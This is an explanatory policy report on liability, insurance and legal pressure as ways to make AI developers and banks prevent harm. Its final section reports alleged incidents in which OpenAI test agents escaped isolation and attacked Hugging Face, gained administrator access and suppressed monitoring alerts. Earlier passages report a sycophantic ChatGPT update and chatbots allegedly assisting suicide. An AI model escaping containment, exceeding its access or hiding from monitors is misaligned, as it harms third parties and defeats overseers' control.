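Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to criminals. These scams cost consumers £460 million in 2023. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund, which is capped at £85,000. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable.

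The sending bank can hold a suspicious payment or phone the customer, and the receiving bank can look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. Once a victim reports the scam, the payment record identifies both banks.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million of payments fell more steeply, from £181 to £116. The evaluation leaves out most long-running investment scams, which victims can take 18 months to report.

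The rule reached every bank at the same time, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and instead looked at which banks improved most. Before the rule, a bank that received stolen money generally paid nothing. After it, the five banks with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. Some of this is because banks usually improve after an exceptionally bad nine months anyway. But bad luck alone can't explain why the worst banks had been receiving at least 25 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as the best ones.

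Interviews support this explanation. One firm that had not signed an earlier voluntary refund code said the rule led to a review run by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added new detection models and began holding risky payments. Banks that already refunded most victims described smaller changes. Publicity had much less effect. The regulator began publishing large banks' fraud records in 2023, but banks used them mainly to compare themselves with each other, and Frontier Economics found no clear sign that customers left the worst performers.

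There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless, which is a common objection to them. This may be because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025. PSR (2026) reports that, over 18 months, banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, although some banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove.

The bigger problem is that criminals adapt. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, and losses to international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, it would cancel more than half of the £73 million. Banks also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork. After allowing for both, and for scams that victims had yet to report, Frontier Economics estimates that the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8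 million a year. It thinks the true figure is higher because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

The rule also doesn't charge online platforms or phone companies, though many scams start on their services and those companies could help prevent them. Splitting reimbursement between banks weakens each bank's incentive to prevent scams. A check that costs the sending bank 60p and prevents £1 of losses is worth making, but it saves that bank only 50p. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026.

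### How far an AI developer resembles these suppliers

A bar, a gun shop and a bank all deal with the customer when they can still stop the harm. So does an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers, since it can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

A bartender can see that a customer is drunk, but an AI developer has a harder time telling who is dangerous. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that the same request to an AI system can be harmless or harmful depending on who made it and why. A bank's security team and a thief might ask the same question about a flaw in the bank's software, and a developer that judges only the words has to refuse both or help both. Wybitul proposes that developers check who is asking and give verified users more access. A developer that did this would be in roughly the same position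 as a gun shop, which still runs the risk that a respectable buyer is acting for someone else.

Identity checks might also allow a rule like the one for card chips, under which a developer pays for misuse only if it skipped a named precaution. That would leave much less to argue about in court. But a chip reliably stops one kind of fraud, and nobody has a safeguard for AI models that works nearly as well.

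Compared with liability for guns or payments, the biggest weakness of liability for AI misuse is that the misuse is hard to trace. A gun has a serial number and a payment has a record, but a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it, if any did. Investigators usually need to catch the culprit, find the account and get the developer's logs. That can happen after a violent crime, and suits alleging that chatbots assisted violence can draw on saved conversations, but it will rarely happen after an ordinary online theft. If investigators trace one theft in 50 to the model that helped, a developer that pays full damages for each traced $10,000 theft pays an average of only $200 per theft. Courts would have to award $500,000 for each traced theft to make the average payment match the harm.

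Under Britain's rule, banks refund scam victims without anyone having to identify the criminal or the software. For scams, making the banks pay may therefore work better than making the developer pay, even when a model wrote every message. But the banks can't make the model safer, and they can't pass the cost back to its developer because they have no contract with the developer.

#### Models that anyone can download

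A developer that publishes its model for download gives up most of these precautions. It can't see requests, close accounts or recall copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. It can only take precautions before release, such as testing what the model can do, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or deciding not to publish. Liability can still influence those decisions, but it can't lead the developer to monitor misuse more closely after release.

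This makes the developer more like a gun manufacturer than a gun shop, except that a model has no serial number and costs nothing to copy. The model runs on the criminal's own computer, so the developer has no logs for an investigator to request.

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi) argues that publishing a model openly should not make its developer immune from liability. Choi sees the case for exempting open models as the same theory that courts once used to protect charities from lawsuits and have since abandoned. That seems right in principle, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding out which model a criminal used.

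Criminals blocked from using a hosted model can also switch to a downloadable one. If half of those a developer blocks switch to a downloaded model that works as well, the developer's safeguards prevent only half as much crime as its records suggest. Scammers' apparent move to payments abroad suggests that this could happen. A clearly weaker downloaded model would be less useful to them, so liability for hosted models should work best for abilities that only the most advanced ones have.

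### Giving defenders a head start

For those abilities, a developer can choose who gets the model first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies Project Glasswing. Selected firms got access to Mythos Preview, a model far better than any public one at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could fix their own software and open-source code. Other firms and independent researchers had to wait.

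Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, asks how such a head start should fit with liability. In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one flaw to break in. The law sets how much of the resulting harm the bank pays for, and a policymaker decides how long the bank has the AI to itself. Liability therefore falls on the bank, not on the AI developer.

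The head start gives the bank time to repair its flaws, and liability determines how much effort it puts into doing so. Full liability can be worse than partial liability because an attacker who expects quick repairs hurries to find a flaw first. Suppose that moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend an extra $3 million, which would cut expected harm by $5 million if the attacker didn't react. If the attacker's extra effort adds back $2.5 million of harm, society has spent $3 million to prevent $2.5 million of harm, and half liability would have been better.

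*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) has a related model in which this reaction is easy to calculate. The attacker chooses its effort a to maximise

(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws and μ the rate at which it repairs them. The value of a break-in to the attacker is v, r is how productive its searching is, and c is what each unit of effort costs. The fraction is the attacker's chance of finding a flaw first. Its best effort is (√(vrm/μc) − m)/r, or nothing if that is negative. With r set to 1 and vr/μc set to 100, the results are:

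| Defender's rate of finding flaws | Attacker's effort | Chance that the attacker finds a flaw first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

As defence improves, the attacker tries harder at first and eventually gives up. The attacker's chance of winning falls throughout, but defence achieves less here than it would against an attacker who didn't react, which is why Gans finds that a defender can spend too much.

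A head start changes this because the attacker can't hurry while it has no access. The longer the bank has the AI to itself, the more liability it should face, and in Gans's main case, a long enough head start makes full liability best. But the head start also makes everyone else wait for a useful product. If the delay does enough harm, the best policy is a shorter head start with partial liability, and if it does even more, immediate release. At the other extreme, the best policy may be to withhold the model. When AI makes both sides better at searching, staged release is the best choice in more situations, though the head start need not be longer.

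These results assume that the bank starts with few exposed flaws, which may not be true of a hospital running twenty-year-old software. Gans's model also has only one defender. Project Glasswing gave a head start only to selected firms, and attackers could have used the flaws those firms disclosed to target the firms left out.

### When other companies build on the model

Most businesses reach customers through products built on someone else's AI model, so lawmakers have to decide who pays when one of those products goes wrong. Tsoy's economic model covers only everyday errors and assumes that the firms building the products pay for accidents. The AI developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers.

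Each firm has a target level of safety and adds to the developer's safety work until it reaches that target. Competition raises the target above the level that would maximise the industry's profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

The developer tends to do too little for a different reason. It has to pay for safety training before it bargains with firms over fees, and it may then capture only part of what the training saves them. Suppose another $18.75 million of training would save ten firms $2.5 million each, or $25 million in total. The training is worth doing, but if the developer can capture only half of the savings, it gets back $12.5 million and loses $6.25 million. The firms would gladly pay it more as a group, but each one bargains separately.

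The developer can invest more than the firms do, and with enough customers it may do all of the training itself, because its training helps every customer at once. But it still invests less than would be best for the whole industry. As long as the firms add training of their own, this shortfall wastes money without making the final product less safe, because the firms still reach their target. Safety suffers only when the firms have stopped adding training and depend on the developer.

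Tsoy also tests what happens if the law makes the developer liable. Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the developer changes nothing except the fees, which rise to cover it. Adding new liability usually improves safety if more training would prevent most of the accidents. If much of the harm is unavoidable, the new cost mainly shrinks the business, which can reduce investment in safety.

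So when companies have contracts with each other, it may not matter much which one the law holds liable. This is true only if they can bargain over safety as well as price, and a small firm buying from a large developer may not be able to. A firm that builds on a downloadable model has nobody to bargain with and must do all of the safety training itself. Tsoy finds that the total amount of safety training is generally lower in that case.

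This reasoning applies less well to deliberate misuse, because a criminal won't sign a contract to cover the developer's losses. If nobody can trace the harm, neither the developer nor the firms pay for it, so they have almost no financial reason to prevent the crime.

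## How lawyers and insurers change the effect of liability

Victims of a crime committed with an AI model usually need the developer's own records to trace the harm to that model, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason not to create them. Lawyers advise companies on what to write down, while insurers often pay the damages and help to choose the lawyers. Both can therefore influence whether the threat of a lawsuit leads a company to improve its engineering or only its defence in court.

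### Why a company might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law for AI but thinks any kind of liability discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A company that studies how its product could hurt people can use the study to show it was careful. But the study may also help victims prove that the product injured them and the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages.

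Suppose a flaw in a model will do $20 million of harm. Without an internal study to use as evidence, victims can recover only 10% of that, or $2 million. A study would let the company fix part of the flaw and halve the harm to $10 million, but victims could then use the study to recover half of their losses, or $5 million. The study would prevent $10 million of harm but increase the damages the company pays by $3 million.

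Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can make them test their products and disclose hazards. AI developers have no comparable regulator, although the new state reporting laws narrow the gap a little. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Some of the worst risks, such as models that evade human control or help people make biological weapons, are still poorly understood, and outsiders depend on developers to study them.

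Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. A company that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less from hiding its carelessness, but it gains more from hiding that its product caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model for download. Publishing is riskier, but misuse of a downloaded model is harder to trace, so the developer has a reason to publish under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a jury might hold that choice against the developer, a deterrent that strict liability lacks.

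Lawyers can also argue for safety inside a company. Under negligence, a developer's chief lawyer can tell managers that testing as thoroughly as the best competitors do might keep the company from being held liable. That argument doesn't work under strict liability, so Ramakrishnan expects lawyers to have less influence there, and engineers and businesspeople more.

Lawsuits bring some information to light, too. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls. In the first suits over suicides linked to chatbots, families alleged that OpenAI had released a model over the objections of its own safety researchers, while OpenAI cited its testing as proof of reasonable care. Both sides used the company's internal safety work to support their case, so a developer isn't always better off without such work.

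### What investigators leave unwritten after a breach

Data breaches offer a way to test this argument, because a breached company has to find out what went wrong when it may also be facing a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. American courts normally let each side in a lawsuit demand relevant documents from the other. The main exceptions, both called privilege here, protect legal advice and material prepared for an expected lawsuit. A company is more likely to keep an investigation confidential if its lawyer directs it.

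Almost every lawyer in the study therefore had their law firm sign the contract with the investigators, alongside the breached company. Several preferred investigators who had never worked for the company, because a court might see a regular supplier's report as ordinary business advice. But new investigators have to learn the network while trying to get an intruder out.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Court rulings seem to have made written reports less common. In 2020 a court ruled that an investigator's report on a breach at the bank Capital One was not privileged. One lawyer used written reports about 75% of the time before that ruling and at most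 25% of the time afterwards.

Lawyers were particularly wary of written recommendations. If investigators suggest nine improvements and the company makes three, the victims of its next breach can ask why it didn't make the other six. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be written up, even though people could learn the most from them.

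Even the company's own technical staff may not learn everything that happened. Lawyers often limited strategic discussions to a few decision-makers and asked technical employees to leave calls after giving their information. Investigators said that without a report, those employees find it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements.

Insurers and regulators learn even less. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), which draws on the same interviews, found that one of the largest American cyber insurers saw a report in fewer than 5% of its claims. Some regulators had given up asking for reports. A state insurance regulator had more success getting them from the companies it supervised, because it could threaten to revoke their licences.

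The interviews are good evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what companies record, but they don't show how much this harms security. Most lawyers thought spoken advice worked as well as written advice, but investigators disagreed. Each group was defending its own profession, and Woods and colleagues didn't trust either to judge the overall effect. Some of the secrecy may be unnecessary, since most incidents never lead to a lawsuit. Law firms that specialise in breaches have a commercial interest in stressing the risk of being sued, and four firms held 38% of the places on insurers' lists of approved lawyers.

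The interviews support only half of Ramakrishnan's argument. Companies disclosed less, but they still investigated because they had to get their systems working again. Lawyers sometimes toned down alarming security assessments made before any breach, and one lawyer told testers to leave a terrible assessment as a draft. Most interviewees still thought the benefits of these assessments outweighed the legal risk. An AI developer may have less need to investigate, because its own business carries on as usual if a criminal uses its model to steal a stranger's savings.

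Higher damages could make companies more secretive. A California privacy law lets people claim $100 to $750 each after a data breach, so a breach affecting a million Californians could cost a company at least $100 million. *Privilege Under Pressure*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that suits under this law have led to more challenges to the confidentiality of investigators' reports. The prospect of such large damages gives companies more reason to improve their security, but also to keep investigators' findings out of writing.

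### Making companies look

The credit card industry's rules avoid this problem. After a breach of card data, they require an approved investigator to examine what happened and share the findings with the card companies. Target ran two investigations after its 2013 breach. One was confidential, for its own lawyers. The other was for the card companies, and Target accepted that victims' lawyers could see it. The threat of lawsuits didn't stop the investigation for the card companies because Target's contracts required it.

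Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for all cyberattacks. They would protect investigators' work whether or not a lawyer is in charge, and in return require companies to disclose specified evidence and analysis. Protection alone would make it harder for victims to hold a careless company to account. A 2022 federal law already requires companies to report attacks on critical infrastructure and provides that reporting doesn't waive privilege.

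For AI, CSIS proposes a federal incident database modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes compulsory reporting for severe incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymous system. Reporting helps only if companies are honest, and California has accused OpenAI of withholding information about incidents. A duty to report known incidents also gives companies no reason to look for others.

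Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures consider penalties for failing to look for harm. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators.

In the earlier example, tripling the damages for a company that didn't do the study would raise what it pays from $2 million to $6 million. Doing the study would then save it $1 million, minus the cost of the study. But the company pays tripled damages only if victims win. If they could recover only 2% of the harm without the study, the company would pay $1.2 million even after tripling, and would still prefer to skip it. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such penalty would be enough, and wants independent inspectors with the legal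 power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

### Whether cyber insurers made their clients safer

Cyber insurance helped to create the secrecy, even though insurers have good reason to find out why a client was hacked so that they can prevent similar attacks on others. A client that discovers an attack calls the insurer's hotline, which a law firm usually answers. The firm then recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list, who typically charge about 30% less than their normal rate. This helps small companies that have no plan of their own. But the investigators depend on those law firms for future work, and the insurer mostly gets its information from the lawyers by telephone.

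Insurers accept this partly because they would have to pay the damages if a report helped the victims win. They also fear losing clients to less demanding competitors. As a result, they know little about which precautions would have prevented the claims they pay.

That ignorance helps to explain why insurers relied on questionnaires and based premiums mainly on revenue. It also affected their response to the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, when they raised premiums and tightened requirements. One underwriter said the insurer had overhauled its approach to ransomware, but that the new approach came "from my understanding and not from real data". The insurer therefore wasn't choosing requirements on the basis of what had worked, though they may still have made clients safer, since an experienced underwriter can guess well.

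Cyber insurance covered at least four million American companies by 2020, about twice as many as in 2016. According to Woods and colleagues, earlier research found that it had little effect on prevention, although researchers were more positive about the help insurers give after an attack. CSIS is more favourable, arguing that underwriters' requirements largely determined companies' security practices, but it adds that insurers never developed a way to verify what clients told them. Companies may therefore have learned from insurers' questionnaires which safeguards they were expected to have, without necessarily using them properly.

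A good way to test whether insurers improve their clients' security would be to follow similar companies as one insurer tightened its requirements and another didn't. Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones wouldn't be enough, because if insurers turn away companies with poor security, their clients will have fewer breaches even if none of them has improved.

A few insurers have started to insist on better information. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigators' report, and another has drafted a policy that would require clients to hand over all such reports.

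### The gaps in AI cover

Most existing business policies don't mention AI, so insurers generally accept that these policies cover it, but that may soon change. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, according to CSIS, and regulators have approved most such requests.

Little specialist AI cover is available. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Beazley asks clients how they manage their AI systems before it agrees to insure them, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it tested itself. These specialist products pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

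An insurance policy that excludes harm caused by AI could make a large company more careful, because the company would have to pay for the harm itself. But a small business that uses an AI agent may have too little money for liability to matter, and if its policy excludes AI harm, no insurer has a reason to check what the agent is doing. Silent cover, where the policy doesn't mention AI harm but may still cover it, is little better, because the insurer carries a risk that it hasn't examined or priced.

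Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they shared data and agreed on standards. Past claims will be a poor guide to prices, because the length of task that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. Insurers would set prices partly by testing a client's system before anything goes wrong, as security companies do when they try to break into a network. They would also encourage or require a structured investigators' report before paying a major claim, which would overcome some of the secrecy in cyber insurance. Many of the contributors work in insurance, so they may be optimistic about what it can do, but the plan addresses the specific reasons cyber insurers learned so little.

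### When insurers act as good regulators

Insurance gives clients less reason to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

Trout first asks what would make a company careless without insurance. The company may be unable to pay for the harm, expect a government rescue, be racing competitors, or underestimate unlikely disasters. The more of these problems there are, the more good an insurer could do. If customers already punish a company for unsafe products, an insurer has less to correct. Trout therefore expects the largest benefits from insuring against catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers.

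The second step is to ask whether the insurer can and will reduce the risk. That depends on the type of client, risk and insurer, and on how much insurers compete. Several of these factors worked against cyber insurance, particularly changing risks and competition between insurers.

Frontier AI has many of the problems in the first step, including founders who may be overconfident and a race for customers. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous lawsuit might also rush out a risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Insurance that paid the claim would remove that temptation.

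But Trout doesn't think the market will produce effective AI insurance on its own. Trout thinks the best arrangement would be a single specialist insurer that covers a few major developers for the catastrophes most policies exclude. Ideally, it would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. The law would have to make them buy the cover, and would stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owned alone.

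A single insurer would avoid some of the problems of cyber insurance, because clients couldn't leave for a competitor that asked fewer questions. It would also have a reason to pay for shared research. An insurer covering all ten developers in the earlier example would save $100 million in claims by funding the $50 million safety project that none of them would fund alone.

Mutual insurance has its own moral hazard. If five developers share losses equally and one causes a $10 billion disaster, that developer pays only $2 billion and the other four pay $8 billion. Members therefore have a strong reason to inspect each other, but the insurer needs the power to charge a careless member more or refuse to cover it. The members might also all be overconfident in the same way.

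Frontier AI meets the conditions in the second step less well. Catastrophes are too rare for an insurer to learn from claims, and nobody yet knows which safeguards would prevent them. If there were only one insurer and it misjudged the risk, no competitor would correct it. The largest disasters could cost more than any mutual could pay, so Trout and colleagues suggest adding government support and bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe.

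### Preventing harm or reducing payouts

An insurer makes more money when it pays less in claims, which it can do by preventing accidents or by fighting claims. In the running example, if victims recover only 15% of their losses, the $0.8 million precaution saves the insurer $0.15 million a year. Lawyers who halve what victims recover would save it the same amount without preventing any harm. If the lawyers cost $50,000 a year, the insurer would hire them and wouldn't require the precaution.

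Ransomware is different because much of the insurer's bill is for the client's own lost business. Better security and working backups reduce that loss, but keeping a report out of court doesn't. This may be why ransomware made insurers more demanding. If so, their response is weak evidence of how they would act when most of the cost comes from lawsuits by other people.

A law that made payment nearly automatic would bring the insurer's interest closer to the public's. Trout finds that insurance works best as regulation when the law makes one party pay without proof of fault. If the insurer in the example had to pay for all the harm, and lawyers could not reduce the bill, the precaution would save the insurer $1 million a year and be worth requiring.

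Even then, neither the developer nor its insurer would pay for a theft that nobody traced to the model, so both would gain if nobody found the evidence. Someone independent of both would need access to the developer's logs and test results.

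## What AI companies did after lawsuits, fines and orders

The public record of how AI companies respond to legal pressure is much fuller for their products than for their research, because anyone can see when a developer changes an app, but outsiders rarely see its logs or test results. The record also consists only of case studies, since courts have decided few of the lawsuits and there is no comparison group of similar companies that weren't sued. The order of events helps a little in judging whether a lawsuit caused a change. A lawsuit can't have caused a change made before anyone expected it, but a change made soon after a lawsuit may still have had another cause.

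### Chatbots and teenagers

Character.AI runs an app where people chat with invented characters. In February 2024 one of its users, a 14-year-old Florida boy named Sewell Setzer, killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October, alleging that the chatbot had manipulated him. The same day, the company announced stricter filters for minors, clearer reminders that the characters aren't real and an alert after an hour of use. These features take more than a day to build, so the company must have started before the lawsuit was filed, and it could have been responding to the death itself or to the prospect of a lawsuit and bad publicity. Two more families sued in December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers.

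The biggest change came a year later, in October 2025, when Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then a federal judge had refused to dismiss Garcia's case, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on them. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so the limit probably hurt its business less than it might seem.

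In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms. The settlements can't have required Character.AI's limit on minors, which came earlier, but the company may have hoped the limit would help it in court.

OpenAI's parental controls followed a similar lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI promised parental controls that day and launched them on September 29. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. A teenager can get around these controls by opening another account.

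OpenAI also changed how it trained the model. In October 2025 it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, and that answers falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. OpenAI measured this itself, but if the figures are roughly right, the new training probably matters more than the parental controls, because it also protects adults, as well as teenagers whose parents never set up the controls.

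OpenAI was also under other pressure at the time of the Raine lawsuit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to its board on September 5 about children's safety, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Both were also reviewing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure. A company has good reason to satisfy officials who could obstruct its restructuring, whatever it expects to pay in court. California's legislature was also considering a bill on children's chatbots, according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025).

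OpenAI can also change a model quickly without a lawsuit. In April 2025, it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it days later because users complained.

### The state lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but used the same lawyers and many identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

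Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

OpenAI replied to the states that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers dated October 30, 16 days after the eight states sued. OpenAI may well have been working on them already, because it had faced private lawsuits over similar harms for more than a year. Meta had also reached a large settlement in August over teenagers' use of social media, and many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those in that case. OpenAI's managers could have learned from Meta's settlement what they might face, much as paper mills learned from fines on their neighbours.

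The states' complaints also raise doubts about the changes OpenAI made in 2025, alleging that some of its guardrails are still easy to get around and that it has rushed out one release after another with too little testing. If courts agree, OpenAI's quick response to the Raine lawsuit left much of the danger in place.

### Pirated books

In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books, which it had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic soon agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to retrain or withdraw any models. A court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

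If a new copy of each book cost $20, the settlement was about 150 times the price of the books. Piracy would have been the cheaper choice only if Anthropic had estimated that it had less than a 1 in 150 chance of having to pay.

Anthropic had changed its practice before the authors sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had become less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project to find another source, then bought and scanned millions of printed books. This is some of the clearest evidence that the threat of liability has changed how an AI company trains its models.

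However, a company can easily and reliably avoid a piracy claim by buying books, whereas no available precaution reliably stops a model from helping a criminal. Anthropic also kept the pirated copies after it had started to worry about them, and it ended up paying for those copies.

### European privacy orders and fines

An order from Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to change more than a fine did. On March 30, 2023, the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. OpenAI changed the product and its policies but did not have to retrain its models.

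The regulator did not fine OpenAI until December 2024. It imposed a €15 million fine, partly because it concluded that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome later annulled the fine. The order worked faster because OpenAI could not serve Italian users until it complied. A company can carry on as before while it appeals a fine, which can take years.

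A company may respond quickly without fixing the problem. The same regulator blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023, partly because the app did not check users' ages. In 2025 the regulator fined Replika's maker €5 million and found that the age checks added since the block were still inadequate.

Some companies don't pay their fines. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from online photographs, and regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of €90.5 million. France added €5.2 million when Clearview did not comply with its order. Clearview has no European office and denies that European privacy law applies to it, and regulators have struggled to collect the money. Under the standard model, larger fines would do little because the chance that Clearview pays is close to zero.

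### Sexual images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and sometimes children into sexual images. On January 9, after widespread publicity, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12.

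California opened its own investigation on January 14. The same day, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) announced a formal demand to stop creating and distributing such images, but it came on January 16, after X's main change. Several governments acted within a week, so nobody can say how much each contributed to that change.

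The restrictions were also incomplete. In early February, Reuters reported that Grok still often produced sexual images for its reporters, even when they told it that the people in the photographs had not consented.

### California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face

These cases all concern what companies sell or the data they collect, but California's lawsuit of November 16, 2026 is mostly about how a company conducts research. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, with safeguards reduced so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. AI agents running on these models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

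OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and says nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

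#### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

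California also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into databases of code that many applications use, public information websites, and foreign government databases containing health information. The state says that in another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

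California blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

The state's complaint includes two of OpenAI's own publications among its evidence (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In October the company reported that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is risky.

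#### What the state wants

California claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. The state asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations.

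It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000, but it might instead count each misleading statement, or each person who saw one, as a violation.

A court order could matter more than the penalties. In an earlier California nuisance case, three companies that had sold lead paint eventually paid $305 million towards its cleanup. But lead paint in homes was a known hazard that inspectors knew how to find and remove. A judge who ordered OpenAI to make its testing safe would have to decide what counts as safe, the same problem a regulator would face.

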